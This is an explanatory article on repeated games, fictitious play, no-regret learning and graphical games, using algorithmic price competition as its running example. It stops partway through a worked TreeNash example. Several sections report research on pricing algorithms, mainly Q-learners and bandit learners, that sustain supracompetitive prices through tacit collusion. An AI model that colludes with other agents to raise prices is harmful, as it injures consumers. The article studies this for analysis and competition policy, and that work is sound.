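# What graphical games and fictitious play can tell us about coordination and collusion among learning AI systems

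## What are repeated games, learning rules and tacit collusion?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. Two of its branches cover players who adjust to one another without a central plan. Research on fictitious play, a learning rule that George Brown proposed in 1951, examines what happens when players repeat the same game and respond to the record of each other's past choices. Research on graphical games, in which many players each affect only a few neighbours, examines how the pattern of connections shapes the result.

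Both questions now matter in practice because firms hand decisions to software that learns while it interacts with other software. Pricing is the standard example. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to price about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015. By 2021, more than 130 companies sold pricing software. These programs might settle on competitive prices, cycle through prices indefinitely, or keep prices high even though nobody instructed them to.

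### One round and many rounds

Suppose two sellers offer similar goods, and each can set a high or a low price. The table gives their profits, seller A's first.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 2, 13 |
| **A prices low** | 13, 2 | 5, 5 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B prices high, A earns 13 from a low price and 10 from a high one. If B prices low, A earns 5 from a low price and 2 from a high one. A earns 3 more from a low price in either case, so pricing low is a dominant action for A, and the same holds for B. Both therefore price low and earn 5, although each would earn 10 if both priced high. The pair (low, low) is a Nash equilibrium because neither seller gains by changing its price alone. This game is an example of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

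A single round like this is the stage game. The repeated game is the whole series of rounds, in which players can react to what happened earlier. A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Recall is the number of past rounds the rule can depend on. If two sellers each choose between two prices and have one round of recall, there are four possible histories and therefore 16 strategies for each seller (leaving aside the opening move and any randomising). With two rounds of recall, there are 65,536. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), two simulated sellers each have 15 prices and one round of recall, so each has to choose a price for 225 possible histories.

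One of the 16 strategies can sustain high prices, even though undercutting pays more in a single round of the table. A seller using it starts high and afterwards prices high only if both prices were high in the last round. When both sellers follow this rule, undercutting gains 3 once and loses 5 in every later round. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Staying high is then worthwhile if 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 5δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 3/8, so a seller need not be very patient to keep prices high.

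According to the folk theorem, which generalises the example, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs as equilibria of the repeated game, including ones better for everybody than the punishment payoff (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*). Here the punishment payoff is 5, which a seller can always secure by pricing low. But pricing low for ever is also an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't determine where learners will end up.

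A learning rule is a procedure that chooses the next action based on experience. Some rules, such as fictitious play, build a model of the opponent and respond to it. Others only track how well the player's own actions have done. Q-learning, the method used in most pricing experiments, is of the second kind. It estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

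### Mediators and regret

Correlated equilibrium drops Nash equilibrium's assumption that players choose independently. It is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. If a mediator drew a combination from it and privately told each player their part, no player would expect to gain by disobeying while the others obeyed. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random, so they tie a third of the time and average −2 a round. A mediator can improve on this by drawing with equal probability from the six combinations without a tie. A player told to play rock knows that the opponent is equally likely to have been told paper or scissors. Rock then averages 0, while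 switching to paper or scissors would produce a tie half the time, so the player obeys.

Players can reach a correlated equilibrium without an actual mediator. In Hartline's example, two players of this game take turns best responding to each other's last move, and they cycle through the same six combinations forever. The frequencies of their joint play match the correlated equilibrium exactly, but the play itself never settles. In a theorem about learners, "converge" can refer to either the frequencies or the play itself.

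A mediator cannot help the sellers in the pricing table. A seller told to price high gains 3 by disobeying, whatever the other seller does, so the only correlated equilibrium is (low, low).

The link between learning and these equilibria runs through regret. External regret is how much better a player would have done with the best single fixed action in hindsight. If the player chose actions a₁ to aₙ while the opponent chose b₁ to bₙ, the regret per round is

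(1/n) × [ maxₐ Σ u(a, bᵢ) − Σ u(aᵢ, bᵢ) ],

where u is the player's payoff. Swap regret makes a finer comparison. It takes each action the player used, looks only at the rounds in which the player used it, and asks what the best replacement in those rounds would have earned.

External regret and swap regret can differ widely, as in rock-paper-scissors. If play alternates between (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors), the first player alternately wins and loses, averaging 0. Always playing rock would also have averaged 0, and always playing paper or scissors would have averaged much less, so external regret is zero. But whenever this player chose paper, the opponent chose scissors, so replacing paper with rock would have turned every loss into a win, which makes swap regret 1 per round.

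Hartline explains that if all players' external regret vanishes, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing a recommended action. If their swap regret vanishes, play approaches a correlated equilibrium.

Both measures hold the rival's past prices fixed, which matters a good deal for pricing. Suppose the two sellers price high for 1,000 rounds and earn 10,000 each. Against the same rival prices, a seller that priced low throughout would have earned 13,000, so each has a regret of 3 per round. But if the rival retaliates by cutting its own prices, the seller could not have earned that 13,000.

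Learners settle down more easily in zero-sum games and potential games than in most others. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, and with two players all the equilibrium notions above give the same payoffs. The pricing table is not zero-sum, since joint profit can be 20, 15 or 10. It is a potential game, meaning that when any one player changes action, a single function changes by the amount that player gains. Here the function can be 3 times the number of sellers who price low, so it takes the values 0, 3 and 6, and every switch from high to low raises it by the 3 that the switching seller gains. If players change one at a time, and only when they gain, each change raises the function until they reach a Nash equilibrium. If both sellers start by pricing high, they end up both pricing low and joint profit falls from 20 to 10, so learners can settle down and still do badly.

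### High prices, tacit collusion and agreement

A record of 1,000 rounds in which both sellers priced high could have at least three explanations. Each program may have tried the low price a few times early on, got a poor result by bad luck and never tried it again. Each program may be ready to answer a price cut with a cut of its own, and the threat of that response keeps both prices high. Or the two managers may have met and agreed to price high.

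All three involve a supracompetitive price, meaning a price above the Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Only the second is tacit collusion in the sense used here, where high prices depend on how the sellers react to each other. The third is an explicit agreement. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) distinguishes collusion from high prices by noting that firms that lobby a government into imposing a price floor get high prices without colluding. He defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. Courts instead ask how firms reached their understanding, and Harrington finds that successful cases almost always include evidence of communication.

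Bichler and his co-authors call persistent high prices from learning algorithms "algorithmic collusion" regardless of the mechanism that produces them. They cite the argument that high prices harm consumers whatever policy the algorithms follow. This definition seems right for measuring harm, but the mechanism matters when choosing a remedy, because high prices sustained by a threat of retaliation need a different remedy from those caused by a failure to explore.

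The distinction can also be hard to draw from behaviour alone. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, whose prices ended on average two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. When they forced one seller to undercut for a single round, the rival cut its price too and both then returned to the old level, which looks like punishment. The forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they computed the most profitable deviation against each rival with its strategy held fixed, it raised profit by 17.5% on average. The apparent punishment would therefore not have deterred a seller that could work out its best response, and prices stayed high because neither program tried the profitable deviation.

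The boundary between tacit collusion and agreement is also disputed. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that highly collusive pricing requires designers to set their algorithms' parameters jointly, and that doing so is explicit collusion. If that were generally true, very little would count as tacit collusion. Harrington, by contrast, opens with a scenario in which two managers independently adopt learning software that neither understands, and he assumes that collusion can follow.

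### What theorems about learning are for

Results about learning in games answer different questions, and much confusion comes from treating them as answers to the same one. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) sorted the field into five agendas. The first, computational, is to use learning to calculate an equilibrium, which was the original purpose of fictitious play. The second, descriptive, is to find out how people, animals or organisations learn. The third, which they call normative, is to determine which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. The last two are for designers. One is to work out how to program a team of controllers with a common goal, and the other is to work out how to build a single agent that earns a high reward among others with goals of their own.

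Success in one agenda may be irrelevant to another. A process whose averages converge to an equilibrium can be used to compute that equilibrium, even if no firm would ever run it and any firm that did would lose money along the way. Someone designing a team of controllers can ignore equilibrium almost entirely, because the controllers cannot depart from their program.

Even best responding can be a poor rule for someone designing a single agent. Shoham and colleagues give a game in which the first player has a dominant action, Down. If that player keeps choosing Down, the second learns to answer Left, and they earn 2 and 1. If the first player instead keeps choosing the dominated action Up, it teaches the second to answer Right, and they earn 3 and 2. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning among several agents cannot be separated from teaching, and a rule designed for a passive environment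 doesn't account for teaching.

Fudenberg and Levine (2007) replied to the article in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*. They rank description and prediction first for economists and reject the third agenda as circular, because it assumes that the learning rules start in equilibrium, which is what the theory should explain. Stone (2007), replying from the side of AI in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that the subject is broader than game theory can usefully frame. Predicting what deployed software will do belongs mostly to the descriptive agenda, but many of the theorems come from the other agendas.

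### Tests for applying a theorem

Whether a theorem applies to a deployed system depends partly on what the agents observe. With full feedback, a program learns after each round what every price would have earned. With bandit feedback, which is closer to a real seller's position, it learns only the profit from the price it set. Hartline describes simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which full feedback led to competitive prices and bandit feedback to supracompetitive ones. Information about rivals matters too. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), where sellers do not all update at once, collusion was fairly robust when the algorithms reacted to the rival's current price but fragile when they reacted to its average price since their last update.

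Agents also differ in what they optimise. A program that maximises this round's profit has no use for a threat about later rounds, but one that weighs future profit may. A third aim is low regret, which is not the same as high profit. Shoham and colleagues point out that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, low regret requires constant defection, which for the two sellers means 5 a round when 10 was possible.

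Most theorems also assume that all agents follow the same learning rule, and usually that there are only two agents. Bichler and his co-authors tested several bandit algorithms and found that prices stayed high only when every seller ran the same version of certain algorithms, such as UCB, which favours actions whose value is still uncertain. When they mixed algorithms, prices fell quickly to the Nash level. Even a shared rule may not be enough to keep prices high. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched their frozen Q-learners with identically designed partners from other training runs, the price premium over the Nash level shrank by 80%.

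A convergence theorem can be irrelevant in practice if convergence takes too long. Exponential Weights, a standard rule that favours actions with good past payoffs, has an expected regret per round of at most 2h√(ln k / n) with k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h. With 15 prices and profits of up to 13, it takes about 1,830 rounds to guarantee an expected regret per round below 1. With bandit feedback, the best bound that Hartline quotes is 2.63h√(k ln k / n), which raises the number of rounds to about 47,500. The average Amazon price reportedly changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, the first guarantee would take about 13 days and the second about eleven months.

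Collusion can be slow as well. The Q-learners above trained for two million rounds, or 38 years at the same pace. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports a newer type of algorithm that can learn to collude within 50,000 rounds, or just under a year. A firm can save time by training its program in simulation, but the program then meets rivals it did not train with, and the re-matching result suggests that it may lose much of what it learned.

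Finally, whether a result applies depends on the game. A proof for zero-sum or potential games may fail in a market that is neither, and a proof about the stage game leaves out threats about future play. Fudenberg and Levine note that a fixed pair of players have reason to influence each other's future play, so the repeated game is the natural benchmark. In a large population with random anonymous matching, players hardly ever meet the same opponent again, so short-sighted play is close to optimal unless they are extremely patient. An outsider may be unable to tell which case applies. Fudenberg and Levine observe that if prices change, the sellers may be out of equilibrium, their costs may have changed, or they may be following an equilibrium of a game that the observer has not written down.

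## How does fictitious play work, and when does it reach an equilibrium?

Fictitious play pairs a belief with a response to it. Each player keeps a weight for every action open to its opponent, adds 1 to the weight of the action it has just observed, and treats the weights as probabilities. If w₀(b) is the starting weight on the opponent's action b, and n(b) is the number of times the opponent has played b, the player's belief is

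μ(b) = [w₀(b) + n(b)] / Σ [w₀(c) + n(c)],

where the sum runs over all the opponent's actions c. The player then chooses an action a that maximises its expected payoff Σ μ(b) u(a, b). That is the whole of Brown's rule.

Suppose two radio operators each choose channel A or B. Each earns 1 if they choose different channels and 0 if they choose the same one, because their signals interfere. An operator who starts with weight 1 on A and √2 on B believes that the other will choose A with probability 0.41 and B with probability 0.59. The operator therefore has an expected payoff of 0.59 from A and 0.41 from B, and chooses A.

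### The smooth version

Under Brown's rule a tiny change in belief can flip a player from always choosing A to always choosing B. Smooth fictitious play keeps the belief but replaces the abrupt response with a gradual one. In the usual logit form, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(q(c)/τ),

where q(a) is the expected payoff of a under the current belief, the sum runs over the player's own actions, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. With τ = 0.1, the operator above chooses A with probability 0.85. As τ falls towards zero the rule turns back into Brown's, and as τ grows the choice approaches a coin toss.

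The formula has two common justifications. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) derives it by having the player maximise expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of its choice probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are, and including it keeps the player trying every action. The other justification goes back to John Harsanyi, and *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) builds on it. Each player's payoffs change slightly from round to round, and only that player sees the changes, so its choices look random to everyone else even though it always has a strict preference.

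### What a fictitious player assumes

Fudenberg and Kreps point out that a Bayesian would use the belief formula if they thought the opponent drew its action from the same unknown distribution in every round, regardless of earlier play. If that were true, a player's actions could not influence the opponent, so it would make sense to maximise the current round's payoff and ignore the future.

But when two players both use fictitious play, each changes its behaviour in response to past play while wrongly assuming that the other does not. Fudenberg and Kreps ask why a player should imagine that its rivals are so different from itself.

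An opponent who understands this mistake can exploit it. Fudenberg and Kreps also discuss Shoham and colleagues' teaching game, in which the first player gains by repeatedly choosing the dominated action Up, with a second player who uses fictitious play. In their payoffs, the second player earns 2 from Right if the first plays Up, 1 from Left if the first plays Down, and 0 otherwise. It therefore chooses Right whenever Up makes up more than a third of the first player's past moves. Against Right, the first player earns 3 from Up and 4 from Down. By keeping Up just above a third of its moves and playing Down otherwise, it averages nearly 3.67 a round, compared with the 2 it would get if both players were short-sighted.

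Fudenberg and Kreps call the combination of repeated meetings and short-sighted play "fairly unsavory". Their main defense of it is for large, anonymous populations, so it does not apply to a market with two or three sellers.

### Where beliefs converge

For two players, Fudenberg and Kreps show that if the frequencies of play converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. If a player's frequencies settled on a mix containing an action that was not a best response to the opponent's long-run frequencies, the player's beliefs would eventually get close enough to those frequencies that another action looked better. The player would then stop using the first action, and its share of past play would shrink to zero, so it could not be part of the mix. This argument assumes that the frequencies converge, and the hard question is whether they do.

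Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that they do in every two-player zero-sum game. Her proof is an intricate induction, but a version in continuous time, which Christopher Harris analysed in 1998, makes the reason easier to see. Let x and y be the two players' frequencies, and let u be the payoff that the first player wants to raise and the second wants to lower. Let b₁ be the first player's best response to y and b₂ the second player's best response to x. The duality gap,

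G = u(b₁, y) − u(x, b₂),

is the total that the two players could gain by best responding to each other's frequencies. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. As play continues, x moves towards b₁ and y towards b₂, both at a speed of 1/t, because each new round counts for less in a longer record. The first term of G therefore changes at the rate [u(b₁, b₂) − u(b₁, y)]/t, and the second at the rate [u(b₁, b₂) − u(x, b₂)]/t. When we subtract, u(b₁, b₂) cancels and leaves −G/t, so the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The cancellation depends on the game being zero-sum. With two separate payoff functions there would be two different terms, and nothing would force them to cancel.

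Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play also converges in potential games, for a different reason. Suppose both players receive the same payoff, which is then the potential. In round t, each player's best response shifts the frequencies of its actions, which raises the potential by roughly the player's possible gain divided by t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit but the potential cannot, so the possible gains must shrink to zero.

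Unless one player has a dominant action, a generic game with two players and two actions each has the same best responses as either a zero-sum game or a game with identical payoffs. When there are ties, convergence can depend on how they are broken. Koichi Miyasawa's 1961 proof for two-by-two games relied on a particular tie-breaking rule, and Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, recounts that Monderer and Aner Sela later found two-by-two games with ties in which another rule prevents convergence.

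Researchers have since found more classes of games in which fictitious play converges. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Wu, Mu and Yang, 2024) lists games in which one player has only two actions and games that players can solve by repeatedly deleting dominated actions. The second class includes the pricing table, where a seller using fictitious play prices low from the first round whatever it believes. The paper adds a class of three-by-three games without a fully mixed equilibrium.

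### Cycles that never die out

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to reach an equilibrium even when two players have only three actions each. In his game, each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. The row player earns one point for matching the column player's number, and the column player earns one point for choosing the number after the row player's, with 1 following 3. The only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing uniformly at random.

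Suppose play starts at (1, 1), with the row player's number first. The column player would rather be one ahead, so it eventually moves to 2. The row player later follows to 2, the column player moves on to 3, and play cycles through (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1). A player switches only when the evidence for the new action outweighs a record that keeps getting longer, so each stage lasts longer than the one before. The switching conditions imply that the ratio of each stage's length to the previous one's approaches 1.47. Once the ratio is close to that value, each stage accounts for about 32% of all rounds played by the time it ends, which is enough to keep pulling the frequencies away from a third each.

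Rock-paper-scissors produces a similar cycle, but the runs grow much more slowly. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) works out the sequence when both players start alike and break ties in a fixed order: one round of the first action, three of the second, five of the third, seven of the first, and so on. After 100 runs the players have played 10,000 rounds, and the latest run makes up only 2% of them. The players never stop cycling, but each new run changes the frequencies of their actions less, and the frequencies converge.

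Both players do better in Shapley's cycle than at the equilibrium. At every stage one of them earns 1, so together they earn 1 a round, compared with two thirds at the equilibrium. Each player's average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, always above the equilibrium payoff of one third.

Fictitious play can fail to converge even when players want to coordinate and a successful match reinforces itself. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) gives two counterexamples. In the first, two groups of academics each announce one of three doctrines, and every doctrine comes in two variants. Both groups want to choose the same variant. The payoffs lead them to choose the same doctrine but opposite variants, then to swap variants, and eventually to carry the squabble to the next doctrine. The first three squabbles last 2, 14 and 74 rounds, and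 each later one is about five times as long as the one before.

Foster and Young acknowledge that this example is fragile. A small change in the payoffs breaks it, and if the groups agree even once, they agree from then on. Their second example is meant to be sturdier. Two lovers who cannot communicate choose seats on a merry-go-round. They would most like to sit side by side, but they can also see each other fairly well from opposite sides. From a suitable starting record, they chase each other around the circle forever. As a remedy, Foster and Young propose that players forget old rounds and occasionally act at random. With both changes, players coordinate with probability one in the long run.

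A small change in payoffs can determine whether fictitious play converges or cycles. *Dynamics in near-potential games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) describes a three-action game in which players each receive slightly more than 1 for choosing the same action, and fictitious play settles on a match. If the payoff for a match is slightly less than 1, the frequencies oscillate as in Shapley's game. Such oscillation is less of a risk in games close to a potential game. In another of the paper's examples, two colleagues can work or shirk, and the payoffs differ by at most 1 from those of a potential game with payoffs of up to 90. Both end up working in at least 88% of rounds.

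### Converging without coordinating

The two radio operators play a potential game, so the frequencies with which they choose A and B must converge to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both start with weight 1 on A and √2 on B. Since they have the same beliefs, they make the same choices, and each observation changes both beliefs in the same way.

| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Both choose | Each earns |
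|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.41 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.41 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.41 | A | 0 |

The pattern continues for ever. The weights never tie, because one is always a whole number and the other never is. Each operator's frequencies approach one half on each of A and B, which is a Nash equilibrium. If the operators chose at random with those probabilities, they would avoid each other half the time and earn an average of 0.5 a round. Instead, they jam each other in every round and earn nothing. Either could have earned 1 in every round by staying put as the other moved.

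Frequencies can therefore converge without the operators coordinating. The theorem concerns how often each operator uses each channel, but the payoffs depend on which channels they choose in the same round. Fudenberg and Kreps give the example of a battle of the sexes in which both players get zero round after round. They doubt that real players would overlook such a striking pattern, but a player using fictitious play cannot notice it, because it counts the opponent's actions without recording their order or what it played in the same round. An outsider who looked only at the two sets of frequencies would also miss the pattern, and would expect the operators to choose different channels in half of all rounds.

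This example requires identical starting beliefs and a symmetric game. If the operators ever happened to choose different channels, the pattern would end, because both would then have more reason to repeat their choices. Fudenberg and Kreps report that for generic payoffs in two-by-two games, the players' actions become uncorrelated in the long run, though they conjecture that lasting correlation is robust in larger games. Identical starting beliefs are, however, more plausible for two copies of one program than for two people.

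Smoothing makes choices random, so the operators can pick different channels by chance. With τ = 0.1, they do so in the first round with probability 0.26. If they do, they repeat those choices in the second round with probability 0.83, and play drifts towards one operator almost always using A and the other B. Smoothing also makes behaviour converge when beliefs do, because the choice probabilities change gradually with the belief. Fudenberg and Kreps prove that in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is mixed, behaviour converges to the equilibrium with probability one when players receive small private payoff shocks. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) modifies Brown's rule in a different way, which makes round-by-round strategies converge in every game where the frequencies already do.

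### How long convergence takes

Robinson's proof guarantees only very slow convergence. It implies that in a zero-sum game where the players have m and n actions, the duality gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten actions each, that is t^(−1/18), so cutting the gap to a tenth could take 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, which would reduce the factor to 100. Rock-paper-scissors fits his conjecture, as did most numerical experiments.

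Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted the strong form of the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). They used a simple game in which both players have n actions and showed that the gap can shrink as slowly as order t^(−1/n). But the players in their example often face ties and have to break them in whatever way slows convergence most, so the conjecture remained open for players who break ties by a fixed rule.

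Wang settled that version too, with a ten-action game that has no ties after the first round and a gap of order t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and play rotates among them. During each visit to a copy, the links undo the progress made in the others, so every visit is like a fresh start. By round t there have been about t^(1/3) visits, and each has raised the best action's cumulative payoff by about t^(1/3). The total is about t^(2/3), and dividing by t gives the order of the gap.

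In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (November 2026) extend the idea to show that no single polynomial rate holds for all zero-sum games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a zero-sum game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player and a gap of order t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. With 20 actions the rate is t^(−1/4), and with 76 it is t^(−1/8). They developed the games with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof by computer.

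Suppose two programs that change prices every ten minutes have played for a week. Cutting the gap to a tenth of its current size would take them about two years at Karlin's rate and nearly two million years at t^(−1/8). The games with the slower rate are purpose-built, however, and Abernethy and colleagues note that Karlin's rate holds for some natural families of games, including generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors. Nobody yet has a general description of the games where it holds.

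Fictitious play can take even longer to reach an equilibrium in potential games. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs games in which both players receive the same payoff and the payoffs are arranged in an inward spiral. With six actions each, the game looks like this.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
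| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players start in the bottom left corner, where each earns 1, and the only equilibrium is near the centre, where each earns 11. If they took turns best responding to each other's latest action, they would get there in ten moves. Fictitious players follow the same path, but they respond to all of the other's past actions. They don't switch to an action deeper in the spiral until it has made up for all the earlier rounds in which it would have earned nothing, and this delay multiplies with each layer.

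For n actions, Panageas and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at least of order 4ⁿ × ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, regardless of how the players break ties. Ignoring constants, that is about 10²¹ rounds for 16 actions. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) establishes similar bounds for regularised learning rules, a family that includes smoothed forms of fictitious play.

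Faizal and colleagues obtain better results for smoothed best responses in zero-sum games. If each player can see the other's choice probabilities, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of equilibrium grows in proportion to 1/ε². If players see only their own payoffs, the number of rounds guaranteed to be enough grows slightly faster than 1/ε⁸. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of rounds by 4 in the first case and by more than 256 in the second.

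### Reaching the equilibria without settling on one

The frequencies of play may never settle, even given unlimited time. Robinson's theorem shows that they approach the set of equilibria, but some zero-sum games have a range of equilibria. One of Moon's examples gives the row player two actions and the column player three, with these payoffs to the row player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
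| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The column player can limit the row player's expected payoff to 1/4 by choosing Right. The row player can guarantee 1/4 by playing Top with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so every mix in that range is an equilibrium strategy.

Suppose the row player's record is inside the range and Bottom has the higher cumulative payoff. The column player chooses Right, which adds the same amount to the scores of Top and Bottom, so Bottom stays ahead and the row player keeps choosing it. The column player switches to Left only when the share of Top has fallen below 1/4. Left adds more to Top's score than to Bottom's, so Top eventually takes the lead and its share starts to climb towards 3/4. Each crossing of the range roughly triples the length of the record, so the swings take longer each time but don't get smaller.

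Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can prevent this. If one player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size, each uses every action, and that player's frequencies start outside the region, then the frequencies never converge to a single point. The players' average payoffs still approach the value of the game, so the frequencies keep moving even when neither player has anything left to gain.

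### Why no rule of this kind works in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that a large class of learning rules, like fictitious play, fails to reach equilibrium in some games. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone does, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play is uncoupled, and so is any pricing program that does not know its rivals' costs and profits. Their theorem covers uncoupled rules that are smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time, and respond only to the current state. No such rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with exactly one equilibrium.

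One of Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs uses three players in a ring, each with two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 1/2. The proof assumes that an uncoupled rule always reaches equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell then change player 3's payoffs slightly, which moves player 1's equilibrium probability slightly, say to 0.51, and leaves the other two at 1/2. In the new game, player 1 must stay at 0.51 when the others are at 1/2. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games and its rule doesn't depend on the others' payoffs, so it must also stay at 0.51 in the original game, where it ought to return to 1/2.

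The same argument applies to each player, so no player tends to correct its own deviation. This means that the matrix describing motion near the equilibrium has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Stability would require all of them to have negative real parts, which is impossible if they sum to zero, so the equilibrium cannot be stable.

The theorem doesn't contradict the convergence results for zero-sum and potential games because, as Hart and Mas-Colell observe, a player's own payoffs in those games carry information about the other player's. It also doesn't rule out every uncoupled procedure. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that players who experiment at random and recall the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability one in any game that has such an equilibrium. But these are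 search procedures, in which players keep trying combinations of actions until they find one that nobody wants to leave.

No-regret learning is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, but in every game it is guaranteed to reach correlated or coarse correlated equilibria. Fictitious play has no such guarantee. Each radio operator in the table earned nothing, but would have earned an average of 0.5 a round by staying on either channel against the same sequence of opponent moves. Each operator's external regret therefore remains 0.5 a round however long they play.

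Lowering the temperature in the logit formula in proportion to 1/√t removes the problem, because smooth fictitious play then becomes a form of Exponential Weights, whose regret per round tends to zero. A no-regret operator gets an average payoff of at least 0.5 in the long run whatever the other operator does, because the other must leave one of the two channels free at least half the time.

Hart and Mas-Colell find it striking that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibrium but not Nash equilibrium, even though only the former involves coordination. They suggest, half seriously, a conservation law that some coordination has to enter through either the equilibrium concept or the learning process. The no-regret guarantee holds whether the operators end up on separate channels and earn 1 each or keep choosing at random and earn 0.5 each.

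## What is a graphical game, and what does it make easier to compute?

The games so far have had two or three players. Games with many more are hard even to write down. If 20 agents each have two actions, a full description lists every agent's payoff for each of the 2²⁰ combinations of actions. That comes to 20 × 2²⁰, or about 21 million numbers. In most large systems, though, an agent directly affects only a few others. A shop competes with the shops nearby, and a radio transmitter interferes only with those in range.

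Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) turned this observation into a definition in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*. A graphical game consists of a graph with one vertex for each player, and a payoff table for each player. A player's payoff depends only on its own action and the actions of its neighbours, the players to whom an edge connects it, so its table has one entry for each combination of those actions. If every player has two actions, a player with d neighbours needs 2^(d+1) entries. Twenty agents with three neighbours each therefore need 20 × 2⁴ = 320 entries in total, instead of about 21 million.

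A network game, also called a polymatrix game, can be even more compact. Each edge has its own two-player game. A player uses the same action in all of its games, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from them. If the 20 agents have ten neighbours each, a graphical game needs 40,960 entries, but a network game needs only 800, eight for each of the 100 edges.

Any game can be written as a graphical game by connecting every player to every other, but the result is no more compact than the full payoff table. In a sparse graph, two players without an edge between them still affect each other through a shared neighbour, as Kearns (2007) points out in *Graphical Games*. Whether an equilibrium is easy to compute depends on how far these indirect effects can spread and whether cycles in the graph can carry them back to where they began.

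### TreeNash on a chain of three players

Kearns and his co-authors devised an algorithm, TreeNash, for graphs that are trees, meaning connected graphs without loops. A chain of three players shows how it works. Suppose three radio operators, Left, Middle and Right, stand in a line and each choose channel A or B. Left and Right are too far apart to interfere with each other, and each earns 1 if Middle is on a different channel. Middle is closer to Right, so it earns 2 for avoiding Right's channel and 1 for avoiding Left's. Let l, m and r be the probabilities with which Left, Middle and Right choose A, and for now allow only 0, ½ and 1.

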